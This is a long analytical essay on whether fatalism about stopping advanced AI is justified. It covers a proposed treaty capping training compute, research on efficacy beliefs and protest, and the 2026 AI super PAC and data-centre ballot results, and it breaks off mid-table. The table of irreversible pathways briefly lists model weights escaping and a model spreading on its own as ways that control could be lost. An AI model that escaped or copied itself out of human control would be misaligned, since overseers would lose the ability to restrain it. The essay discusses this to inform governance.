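His answer assumes an international agreement under which governments ban any training run that uses more than a set amount of compute. They move all large groups of AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that would let people train powerful models with less compute. Each country can check that the others are complying. People could keep using existing models, as long as none could already cause a catastrophe or help build a system that could.

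The agreement concentrates on training because a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to watch every small cluster that could run a copy. The weights of a leading open model take up about one terabyte, so they fit on an ordinary hard drive. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted.

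Barnett describes 15 ways states could lose the ability to restrain AI. He sorts them into four groups and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | People find ways to defeat monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips; too many factories can make new ones | |
| Training limits | | Developers learn to train across many small sites; limits on research fail | Algorithms keep getting more efficient; a new method needs far less compute |
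| Dangerous models | | | A developer trains one; its weights get out; a model spreads on its own |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules | Society comes to depend on AI; AI development spreads to more countries, or the great powers fall out | |

Political obstacles, such as corporate lobbying or China's unwillingness to accept inspectors, are among the easiest to reverse, even though people who think action is hopeless usually point to them. A government can change its position after an election or a frightening accident, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of their nuclear sites while deeply distrusting each other. Technical progress is harder to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget an efficient way to train a model.

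Gains in efficiency may also set the tightest deadline. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model would take 100,000 chips to train today, and inspectors cannot find clusters of 100 chips or fewer. The compute needed would have to fall by a factor of 1,000 before someone could train the model in secret, which would take about 6.3 years (ln 1000 / ln 3) at the slow rate and about 1.7 years at the fast one. The fastest estimate comes from a colleague of Barnett's at MIRI, and restrictions on research would slow progress. Still, the range shows why he thinks governments could not restrain AI for more than a few months without some limits on research.

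### Urgency or fatalism?

Barnett intends his paper as a case for urgency. He recommends measures well short of a halt, including tracking chips, building location checks into new ones, keeping chip-making concentrated in a few places, and starting to share information with China. He believes these would cost relatively little now and would keep a halt possible later. The strategy fits Collingridge's thinking, since it doesn't depend on foreseeing the danger exactly and aims to keep the cheap options open.

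But a fatalist could also draw on the paper. Barnett says that the points of no return are invisible, and that we may learn where one was only after passing it. A fatalist could reply that we have probably passed one already. Barnett's definition of a "catastrophically dangerous" model makes this reply easier to defend, because it includes any model that can substantially help to develop a directly harmful one. Today's models already write much of the code at AI companies. If that counts as substantial help, the event he ranks as almost impossible to reverse has already happened.

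Most of Barnett's pathways make restraint harder or less reliable but not useless, so the fatalist's conclusion doesn't follow from them. If smugglers have hidden 5% of the world's AI chips, an agreement covering the other 95% could still prevent the largest training runs and give researchers more time.

Barnett's assumptions are also arguably too demanding. He wants a system in which rivals can be nearly certain that nobody is training a dangerous model anywhere. Nuclear restraint never came close to that standard but still limited the number of nuclear powers. As Barnett points out, a secret AI project would need electricity, money, and skilled researchers as well as chips, and somebody might notice the researchers' disappearance from public work. Governments could combine imperfect inspections with other measures, such as liability for developers and better defences against cyberattacks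 and engineered diseases. Many of these measures would still be useful after a dangerous model had escaped. Barnett acknowledges that his analysis matters less to governments willing to accept less certainty.

Whether they should accept it depends on how bad a single failure would be. If one uncontrolled system could end civilisation, his standard is reasonable. If early failures are likely to be serious but survivable, like the Hugging Face breach, an imperfect agreement is well worth having, and governments will probably get the chance to improve it.

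His claim that the first steps have few drawbacks is more doubtful. He suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and having them rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. This would make chips easier to find, but it would also give more business to a few technology giants, some of which build frontier models. He lists the growing influence of AI companies as one of the obstacles.

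At least one of Barnett's recommendations does not have to wait for legislation, because the American government already has the power to restrict chip exports. In May 2026, it cleared the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese firms, according to a Reuters report that Barnett cites. In November, it tightened the restrictions on China again.

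## What does believing that nothing can be done do to people and lawmakers?

A false belief that a disaster is unavoidable can help cause it. Suppose 1,000 people in a town want the council to reject a chemical plant. The council will probably reject the plant if 800 of them come to the hearing and approve it if only 50 do. Each would give up an evening for a campaign with a fair chance, but not for a hopeless one. If they all think the council has already decided, they stay at home, the council approves the plant, and everyone concludes that going would have been a waste of time.

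Psychologists use the term "efficacy belief" for a person's belief that their own action, or their group's, can make a difference. People who argue that fatalism is self-fulfilling start from the claim that those with weak efficacy beliefs take part less in politics. They then assume that governments do less when fewer people take part, and that this makes the feared outcome more likely. A fatalist can accept the claim about participation and still reject the rest, because if the outcome is already fixed, lower participation doesn't change it. Psychologists have mostly studied participation, which is only the first step of the argument.

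### Confidence and taking part

The standard evidence comes from two reviews that pool earlier studies of protest and similar action. In *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action*, van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears (2008) combined 53 samples (12,758 people) that measured whether people thought their group could solve its problem by acting together. The average correlation between this belief and collective action was 0.34, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In *Toward a comprehensive and potentially cross-cultural model*, Agostini and van Zomeren (2021) did a larger review, with 403 samples and 123,707 people across all the motives they studied. Their online supplement, *Coding Western vs. non-Western*, separates what people intended to do from what they did.

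| Correlation of efficacy belief with | 2008 review | 2021 review |
|---|---|---|
| Intentions to act | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Behaviour | 0.25 | 0.24 |

If 100 people out of a group of 200 went on a march, a correlation of 0.25 would mean that about 62 of the marchers came from the half with more confidence in their group and about 38 from the half with less. Confident people are more likely to take part, but many of them stay at home, and many doubters march.

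It is harder to show that confidence causes participation. Someone with politically active parents may be both more confident and more likely to march. Marching can also make people more confident, and some of these studies measured behaviour by asking people what they had done in the past, so the action came before the belief that was supposed to explain it. Of 216 efficacy results in the 2021 review, only 7 came from studies that allowed a causal reading. Those 7 averaged 0.40, but with so few results the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.54.

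The 2008 review found the same average correlation, 0.36, in studies that allowed causal conclusions and studies that did not, and van Zomeren and colleagues took this as support for a causal effect. But they counted a study as causal if the belief predicted later action, which does not rule out a shared cause such as having politically active parents. Experiments produced a higher correlation (0.49) than other studies (0.31), so the best evidence for a strong effect comes mostly from laboratories rather than real protests.

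Efficacy also mattered less when a group's disadvantage was built into society, like sexism (0.25), than when it came from a particular event, like a planned wind farm nearby (0.39). Opposition to a local data centre looks much like opposition to a wind farm. Fear of superintelligence fits neither category well, because it concerns a danger to everyone rather than one group's grievance. These figures are therefore only a rough guide to what people would do about it.

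People who are confident in their group may still not act if they think the situation can't change. Smadar Cohen-Chen and Martijn van Zomeren found in 2018 that people's belief in their group's efficacy predicted their willingness to act only when their hope was high. Campaigners who praise their movement's strength may therefore have little effect on people who believe superintelligence is coming whatever any movement does.

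### Gloomy messages and small sacrifices

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 short interventions or to a control group that read a passage of literature. The intervention that used "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1% (plausible range 9.8% to 14.6%), the largest effect in the study.

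Besides sharing a post, which takes a few seconds, participants could help through a duller task. They searched pages of numbers for certain combinations, and each completed page, up to eight, paid for one real tree. Several interventions, including the gloomy messages, reduced planting, and none increased it. The drop was limited, with every group still averaging between four and six trees.

One possible reason is that the messages made planting a few trees seem futile against so large a problem. Another is that people may have grown bored, since the interventions that reduced planting also took the longest and the tree task always came last. Vlasceanu and colleagues found that some of the negative effects remained after they adjusted for time, but they regard futility as one explanation among several. The gloomy messages also lowered support for climate policy among people who already doubted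 climate change, which may matter more to a government than the drop in tree planting.

Another intervention tried to strengthen efficacy beliefs with examples of people who had succeeded by acting together. It raised support for climate policy among people who already believed fairly strongly in climate change, but by less than the most effective intervention for policy support, writing a letter for a child to read in the future, which added only 2.6%. It did not lead people to plant more trees. Because the researchers assigned people at random, this is better evidence of causation than most of the protest studies. It suggests that a short message about efficacy has a small effect on opinions and perhaps none on effort.

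Telling people about their own contribution to the problem does not seem to help either. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a later, similar comparison, found that feedback on a person's own carbon footprint failed to change behaviour. British Petroleum first developed and promoted tools for this kind of feedback. They direct attention to what one household can do, where the "drop in the ocean" argument is most convincing.

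### Learning to like what seems likely

Fatalism might also weaken people's wish to prevent an outcome. In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002), Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost gave Americans different forecasts of the 2000 presidential election, some favoring George W. Bush and others Al Gore. Democrats and Republicans rated a candidate's victory as more desirable the likelier it seemed, even when he belonged to the other party. People without a party did not show this pattern, perhaps because they had less disappointment to soften.

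If AI has the same effect, someone who becomes convinced that superintelligence is coming will start to find reasons to welcome it. But later studies suggest that expecting a change does less to make people favour it than living with it does. In 2018 the psychologist Kristin Laurin published surveys taken just before and just after three real events, including a restriction on plastic water bottles in San Francisco and the inauguration of Donald Trump. People viewed the changes more favourably once they had happened, although they had known for weeks or months that they were coming. Her studies did not directly repeat the 2002 experiment, but they suggest that its finding has limits. The engineer Teslo met expected an AI to rule humanity but had not learned to like the idea.

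### Underestimating everyone else

People can also be too pessimistic about one another. *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (2024), by Peter Andre and colleagues, reports a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Respondents said whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and estimated how many others in their country would. On average, 69% said they would, but respondents guessed that only 43% of others would, and they underestimated the share in every country.

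Agreeing to a donation in a survey costs nothing, so far fewer than 69% would probably pay if asked for the money. People who guessed 43% may have been closer than the survey to the share who would pay. But they still underestimated how many others would say yes, and that mistake alone can keep people from acting.

Suppose 69 of 100 neighbours would each join a scheme to insulate their street if they expected at least half the street to join. They all guess that only 43 would join. Nobody joins, and the lack of interest seems to confirm the guess. This is an assurance game like the one between North and South, except that the neighbours need only a correct count. If someone published the true figure and the 69 believed it, they could go ahead without changing their minds about anything else.

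Experiments that tell people how many others hold a view have had mixed results. In Riyadh, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked young married men how many others in their group supported women working outside the home. Most guessed too low. The researchers then told a random half the correct number. Of the men who were told, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the rest. In Vlasceanu and colleagues' experiment, however, correcting people's mistaken ideas about what others thought of climate change had no effect on their beliefs, support for policy or willingness to share information.

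In Hong Kong, correcting students' beliefs about turnout had the opposite effect. Before a pro-democracy march in 2016, Davide Cantoni and colleagues told students how many of their fellow students planned to go. Those who learned that more planned to go than they had expected became less likely to go themselves. Like the households on the potholed lane, they seem to have left the effort to others. News of wide support probably encourages people who are afraid to act alone, but it may discourage those who think enough others will act without them.

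Lawmakers can misjudge the public too. During a special session of the New Mexico legislature in 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson sent randomly chosen legislators poll results from their own districts on a spending proposal. Those legislators were more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. A politician who wrongly assumes that voters don't care about a danger may therefore act against it after seeing a poll showing that they do.

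### Inevitability in the Senate

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for shared assumptions about AI in six hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She read about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses, marked passages, and grouped them by theme. Three ideas recurred: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that it was inevitable, and that American companies had to build it to protect American values.

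William Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, mentioned that some experts wanted a pause in AI development, but he said, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the industry to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcement. Leach argues that industry witnesses supplied the idea that AI development is inevitable, and that this idea led Blumenthal to dismiss laws that would slow AI down.

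Her reading shows convincingly that people in the room used the idea to argue against a pause, but not how common the idea was, because she doesn't count the passages for each theme or report that a second reader checked her sorting. The industry's dominance is also less clear than she suggests. She writes that its representatives were ten of sixteen participants, but 21 people testified, and she lists only eight of them as wholly in the technology industry.

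The claim about influence is weaker still. Booker spoke of the genie at the first hearing, but the remark she quotes from Dally comes from the third, so Booker cannot have picked it up from him there. Both men may have absorbed a cliché that was already common. A senator who opposes a pause for other reasons, such as fear of China, may also find it convenient to say a pause is impossible. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know what senators believed before the hearings and whether those who changed their minds then voted differently.

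Blumenthal's later conduct also suggests that fatalism about one policy need not make a lawmaker passive on others. Less than two months after his remark about a pause, he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed an independent body that would license developers of the most advanced models. His prediction that a pause would not happen may still have done some damage, because senators help decide whether one does.

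Leach thinks the industry contradicts itself when it calls AI unstoppable and also warns that heavy regulation would stifle it. But both claims can be true if AI will inevitably be developed somewhere in the world and the United States could easily lose its lead. A lawmaker who believes this has a reason to hurry, which fits the earlier finding that governments convinced of AI's inevitability decided to lead its development.

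### What polls on AI measure

Polls show broad public support for restraint. In the autumn of 2025, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults and reported that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever, and that only 5% favoured fast development with little regulation. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, which is a reason for some caution about the survey's wording.

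In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 58% of American adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far, and 62% had little or no confidence that it could regulate AI effectively. At least 20% must have held both views, since the two shares add up to 120%. Distrust of government evidently does not stop people from wanting it to act, though it may stop them from giving up their time to campaign for action.

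These answers show what people want and whom they trust, but not whether they think anyone could slow AI. No published experiment appears to have changed that belief and then measured support for regulation. A correlation between the two would not show that fatalism lowers support, because people who dislike regulation have a reason to call it hopeless. A researcher could randomly assign some people to read Barnett and colleagues' case that full automation is inevitable and others to read Drago's reply, then invite everyone to write to their representative. Until someone runs such an experiment, the claim that fatalism lowers support for AI policy will rest on analogies with climate change and protest.

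### When alarm and despair mobilise

Many people act without much confidence that they will win. In the 2008 review, feelings of injustice, such as anger, correlated with collective action at 0.49, more strongly than efficacy did. Agostini and van Zomeren found that moral conviction was also among the strongest motives. Someone who thinks it is wrong to build a machine that could kill everyone may protest for that reason alone.

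Alarm can also spread a message to people who would otherwise ignore it. In the 63-country experiment, gloomy messages increased sharing even among climate sceptics. Luca Cian, one of the researchers, pointed out in an article from Darden, his business school, that communicators often avoid such messages for fear of paralysing people. *Emotional reactions to climate change predict climate-friendly outcomes in 63 countries* re-examined data from the 5,167 people who had seen the gloomy messages and rated emotions including fear, hope and helplessness. The link it reports between emotions and climate-friendly outcomes is a correlation, however, and people who already cared about the climate probably felt more to begin with.

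Better evidence comes from research on frightening messages in general, most of it about health. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 people and found that such messages usually changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour modestly. The messages worked better when they also told people what they could do about the danger. If the same holds for AI, a warning about extinction should have more effect when it also names a bill people can support.

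Complete despair about survival does not always make people passive. The sociologist Rachel Einwohner studied the Warsaw Ghetto, where many Jews at first hoped to live through the war by working for the Germans. Organised armed resistance grew after the mass deportations of 1942, when those who remained concluded that the Germans meant to kill them all. The fighters of April 1943 believed that nothing they did could save the ghetto but that they could still choose how they died, and many said they were fighting for honour.

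## Do protest, lobbying and elections change technology policy?

In November 2026, American voters elected to Congress two politicians who had written state AI laws, and approved limits on data centres in about forty towns. It is hard to tell whether political action causes changes in policy, because movements tend to grow when opinion is already shifting. A law that follows a wave of protest might have passed without it. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2017) quotes a correspondent who could easily name protests that changed policy in dictatorships, such as those in Eastern Europe in 1989, but found it harder to think of clear examples from democracies.

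### Rain on tax day

On 15 April 2009, the deadline for American tax returns, at least 440,000 people attended rallies of the Tea Party, a new conservative movement against taxes and government spending. We can learn little about the rallies' effects by comparing places with large and small ones, because conservative counties probably had larger rallies and would have elected more Republicans anyway.

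In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) used the weather to get round this problem, since fewer people go to a rally in the rain. Among counties with the same usual chance of rain in April, luck determined which were wet that day, so the rain served roughly the same purpose as drawing lots in the air raid. They compared 2,758 counties, counting a county as wet if it got at least a tenth of an inch of rain, and adjusted for differences in population, region and past voting. Wet and dry counties had voted similarly before the rallies.

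Rain cut attendance by about half. The table shows how places where it stayed dry differed afterwards.

| Outcome | Difference where it stayed dry |
|---|---|
| Local Tea Party organisers in 2010 | About 13% more |
| People who strongly supported the movement in October 2010 | About 6 percentage points more (the average was 12%) |
| Share of the population voting Republican for the House in 2010 | 1.04 points higher (the average was 15%) |
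| Share of the population voting Democratic | No clear difference |
| Voting record of the local member of Congress in 2010 | 3 to 4 points more conservative on a 100-point scale |

The last difference amounts to about one extra conservative vote out of 24. Dry weather raised the share of the population at a rally by 0.082 percentage points and the Republican vote by 1.04 points, so each extra protester was associated with about 12 or 13 extra Republican votes. The plausible range is about 4 to 21.

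Most of those voters can't have been at the rally. Madestam and colleagues think the rallies worked by bringing together people who then set up local groups and kept recruiting. If politicians had only learned from the rallies what their constituents already thought, the effect should have faded as they got other information, but it was still there in 2010.

The method assumes that rain affected the election only through the rallies. Mellon's *Rain, rain, go away* reviewed 289 studies and identified 194 potential violations of this assumption in research that uses weather this way. His criticism probably weakens studies of election-day rain more than this one, in which the rain fell a year and a half before the vote. Rain also falls on whole regions at once, so the 2,758 counties provide far fewer than 2,758 independent trials. To check for coincidence, Madestam and colleagues repeated the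 comparison using rainfall on other days between 1980 and 2008, and no other day produced a combined effect as large.

Some of their estimates are hard to take literally. They calculate that a dry day made Democratic members of Congress 9.4 percentage points more likely to retire, although only 4.7% of those Democrats retired. The rallies probably helped Republicans, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

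### Fourteen waves of protest

Estimating how often movements succeed requires studying many of them, including those that fail. *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests* (Gethin and Pons, 2024) covers nearly every protest in the United States from 2017 to 2022 and identifies 14 waves, on subjects including the environment, guns, immigration and women's rights. It compares opinion, voting and legislation before and after each wave began, and compares places with many protesters to places with few.

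The protests that Gethin and Pons studied set off a lot of online activity but had minimal effects on almost everything else. The exception was the Black Lives Matter protests after a police officer killed George Floyd in 2020, which increased support for the Democrats and led politicians to do more about racial issues. Gethin and Pons suggest that disruptive protests work better than orderly ones. They may be right, but they also found that violent protests can cause a backlash, and the 2020 protests were also unusual in their size and in following a killing that millions of people had watched on video.

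These results conflict with the Tea Party study less than they seem to. The 2009 rallies launched a network of local groups that worked on elections for the next year and a half, while many later marches left little organization behind. A method that looks for changes soon after a protest begins could also miss a slow effect. The evidence suggests that a march against an AI company will probably change very little by itself, and that it matters more whether the marchers are still meeting six months later.

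### The movements against the bomb

Researchers can't use rainfall to study nuclear weapons treaties, because a handful of leaders negotiated them for whole countries. Historians have to rely on what those leaders said and wrote.

Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the movement against nuclear weapons, argues that the movement forced governments into restraint they would not otherwise have chosen. Protests against testing spread around the world after an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 contaminated a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive fallout. Scientists in St Louis collected baby teeth to measure the radioactive strontium in them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended tests in 1958, though they later resumed. In 1963 President Kennedy used Norman Cousins, a founder of the leading American campaign against testing, as a go-between with Khrushchev.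 Cousins then helped organise the campaign that persuaded the Senate to approve the partial test ban.

Wittner makes a similar case about the 1980s. The American freeze campaign wanted both superpowers to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons, and in June 1982 it drew about a million people to New York. Huge crowds in Western Europe marched against new American missiles. President Reagan had offered in 1981 to cancel those missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own, and in 1987 the two countries signed a treaty on those terms. Wittner credits the protests with pushing Reagan towards talks and influencing the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

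Other historians give most of the credit to strategy and to the leaders themselves. On their account, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened both governments, and a test ban suited them because it would make it harder for other countries to develop the bomb. It also restricted them little, since they could go on testing underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. In the 1980s, NATO deployed the new missiles despite the marches, and Reagan won 49 states in 1984 against an opponent who supported the freeze. By 1987 the movement had shrunk, but Gorbachev needed to spend less on weapons and Reagan had long hated the idea of nuclear war.

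Wittner's best evidence is that officials complained about public opinion in secret documents, where they had no reason to flatter protesters. These complaints show that officials felt pressure, but not what they would have done without it. Both accounts could be partly right. Protest may have made leaders want an agreement, while strategy determined which one they would sign. The test ban fits this explanation because it ended the fallout that had frightened the public but left the generals free to develop new warheads.

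### A veto and a vote of 99 to 1

Early political fights over AI were mostly between organised groups, and few people protested in the streets. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, proposed SB 1047, a bill on models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to follow a written safety plan and be able to shut a model down, and it would have allowed the state to sue them over catastrophic harm.

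The Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm and the youth group Encode Justice were among the bill's sponsors. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, as did the actors' union. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, along with several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

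The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models without considering how people used them. Nobody can tell how much the lobbying influenced him. A year later Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The campaign for SB 1047 probably helped bring about this law.

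In 2025 the industry's allies tried to stop the states from regulating AI. The House passed a budget bill that would have blocked state AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz led the effort in the Senate, and investors and large technology companies wanted one national set of rules. Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed the ban, as did 17 Republican governors, child safety groups and Dario Amodei. Senator Marsha Blackburn, whose state of Tennessee had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

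The margin makes the ban look less popular than it was. After the compromise collapsed, the ban's supporters gained nothing by voting to keep a measure that was going to lose anyway, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. Still, a coalition that included few wealthy companies had defeated some of the richest companies in the world.

### Two networks in the 2026 midterms

The industry responded by preparing for the next elections. In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These committees can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Supporters of stricter rules set up a rival, Public First. The figures come mainly from NDTV Profit (2026) and Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

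| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Best-known backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic and Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races still uncalled | 10 |

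Other totals are lower because they cover fewer races or a shorter period. Stan cites a tracker's total of $79 million for AI super PAC spending on House and Senate races.

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a candidate in a Democratic primary in New York who had co-written the state's law on frontier AI, the RAISE Act. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $21.3 million on his race, or 42% of their primary spending. Bores lost, even though Public First spent about $15 million to help him, almost twice the $8 million that Leading the Future spent against him. That gap weakens the claim in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) that technology money defeated him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

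The victory may have done Leading the Future more harm than good. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Public First could point to House wins by two lawmakers with experience writing AI laws. Wiener won in California, and Manny Rutinel, who helped design Colorado's AI law, won in that state. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Public First had transferred $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener.

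### Why the win rates prove little

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races, but the network mostly backed people who were going to win anyway. A group that backed 40 candidates in safe seats, each with a 97% chance of winning, and 8 in close races, each with a 50% chance, would expect about 43 winners even if it didn't change any votes. Leading the Future had 41. A few days before the election, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

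A group may back candidates who are already likely to win because it wants access to them later, but this does not always work. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then publicly supported the kind of state AI laws that the group's donors oppose.

Public First's lower rate of 59% is also hard to interpret. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and will have a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). With a swing that large, many of the Democrats Public First supported would have won without its help, and many Republicans would have lost whoever supported them. Rutinel won a district that a Republican had carried by less than a percentage point in 2024. San Francisco would have elected a Democrat in any case, so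 Wiener's win matters only to the extent that he does more about AI than another Democrat would have.

The same problem affects the most striking defeat. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. But Republicans also lost in Texas, despite about $224 million from Elon Musk, so something much larger than AI was affecting these elections. To test whether AI mattered, researchers could compare Democrats who campaigned on it with Democrats in similar districts who didn't.

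Polls suggest that many voters worry about AI but few consider it the most important issue. An NBC exit poll found that two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank that favours light regulation, cites an October poll in which fewer than 1% of voters called them the most important issue, and a Gallup poll that ranked them tenth out of eleven. These findings can both be true, because voters may care about AI and still give more weight to other issues, such as the price of food.

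Even voters who cared about AI were often worried about something other than dangerous AI. Jamil Davis, who organised voters in northern Florida, told Mother Jones that people on the doorstep almost always brought up utility bills and data centres (*Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026). FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that the pollster Keith Durkin found similar worries about electricity bills in Ohio's cities, suburbs and farming areas. A new member of Congress could satisfy these voters by making technology companies pay for their own power, without doing anything about superintelligence.

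### Forty victories against data centres

Local votes on data centres produced much clearer results. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 local measures in ten states on 3 November, of which 40 went in favour of limits. FOX 2 Detroit cites a consultancy's count of 44 successful restrictions. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) reports that 46 of the 47 measures decided over the whole year went in favour of limits. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people.

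That record also partly reflects selection, because citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures, and people are more likely to collect signatures where they expect to win. Ohio alone accounted for 21. But opposition extends beyond the towns that voted. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites an October poll in which 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres. *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (The New Republic, 2026) cites a national survey by the news site Heatmap in which 75% of people opposed building them in their own communities.

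Many of the limits are milder than the headlines suggested. Granville, Urbana and at least three other places in Ohio voted for outright bans, while Conneaut, Defiance and others in the state banned only data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. Those narrower bans would still block the sites where companies train frontier models, which can need hundreds of megawatts. Some measures elsewhere last only 180 days, but one in Kansas lasts ten years, and only another public vote can reverse it. It bans any data centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

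It is harder to say whether the opposition has stopped data centres or moved them. Data Center Watch, a research project run by the security firm 10a Labs, counted 20 projects worth $98 billion that local opposition helped to block or delay between late March and June 2025. Heatmap counted at least 25 cancellations in all of 2025. The Data Center Watch figure combines delayed projects with blocked ones, and neither count subtracts what the developers built elsewhere instead. Both counts also predate the 2026 votes, which will often not affect existing plans because state law in many places protects projects that already have approval.

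Some data centre construction will certainly move elsewhere. If a developer has 50 suitable sites and 10 towns refuse, it can build at one of the other 40. Each town that votes no protects itself but makes it slightly more likely that a neighbouring town gets the noise and the power lines. The Cato Institute warns that the work may also go abroad, citing Google's plan to spend $15 billion on data centres in Malaysia. A statewide pause on grid approvals, such as the one in Texas, is harder to escape than a ban in one town, though a company can still build its own power plant or choose another state. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, has called for an immediate moratorium.

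Some indirect evidence suggests that moving a planned data centre is expensive. According to National Law Review, early market commentary suggests that data centres with power and permission are becoming more valuable because new ones are harder to build. If developers could easily build elsewhere, the bans would have added little to the value of finished data centres. Local opposition has therefore probably slowed construction somewhat and benefited the companies that built first.

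Local voters are unreliable allies for people who want to slow frontier AI. National Law Review advises developers to pay for their own infrastructure or generate power on site to win over these voters. A company that takes this advice could remove much of the opposition and still train the same model.

### Money against opinion

Olson's theory predicts that a few companies with billions at stake will organise better than millions of voters with a vague worry. The data-centre votes are an exception. Data Center Resistance, a group that opposes data centres, says technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. Its figure may be too high, but the companies lost nearly everywhere. Voters already knew what they thought about a building down the road and about their electricity bills, so advertising could do little to persuade them. The measures also needed only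 one public vote.

Campaign money is more useful where few people are paying attention. UA.News reports that Leading the Future concentrated on primaries because it thought it could do more there to raise candidates' profiles and shape their views on AI. The Bores race may also have frightened politicians who were never targeted. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told *WIRED* that the network had tried to intimidate lawmakers into keeping quiet about AI safety. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks members of Congress now fear voters on this issue more than the industry's money.

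Companies have another advantage in Washington, because it is easier to stop a law than to pass one. A federal bill has to get through the House, reach 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and then avoid a presidential veto. If it has a 70% chance at each stage, it has only a 34% chance of getting through all three, and its opponents need to stop it only once. This helped the companies that opposed SB 1047, which needed only the governor's veto, but it hurt those that wanted Congress to block state laws, because they had to get a bill passed. Advocates of the bills now before Congress also have the harder task of passing a law.

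The AI industry is also divided, which Olson's theory does not predict. Anthropic's support gives a worried public a wealthy ally, though Sledge notes that the company barred a nonprofit linked to Public First from spending Anthropic's donations on elections. Amodei himself gave the network $1 million. Stricter rules could cost Anthropic money, but they might also suit the company because it already does much of what they would require. Public First has no reason to support a complete halt, and NDTV Profit describes both networks as promoters of AI.

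People who distrust the whole industry had much less financial support. Guardrails Alliance, which has promised to oppose candidates backed by AI companies, spent more than $1 million to oppose the California congressman Jimmy Gomez and $300,000 to support Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who defeated him.

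## Has anything done so far changed the course of AI?

In the second half of 2026, AI companies promised to be more careful, let outside inspectors in, and in two cases paused some of their work. Whether any of this changed the course of AI depends on what counts as a change. The table lists possible changes from easiest to hardest.

| Rung | What changes | Why it may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
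| Words | What companies and governments say they will do | They may not do it |
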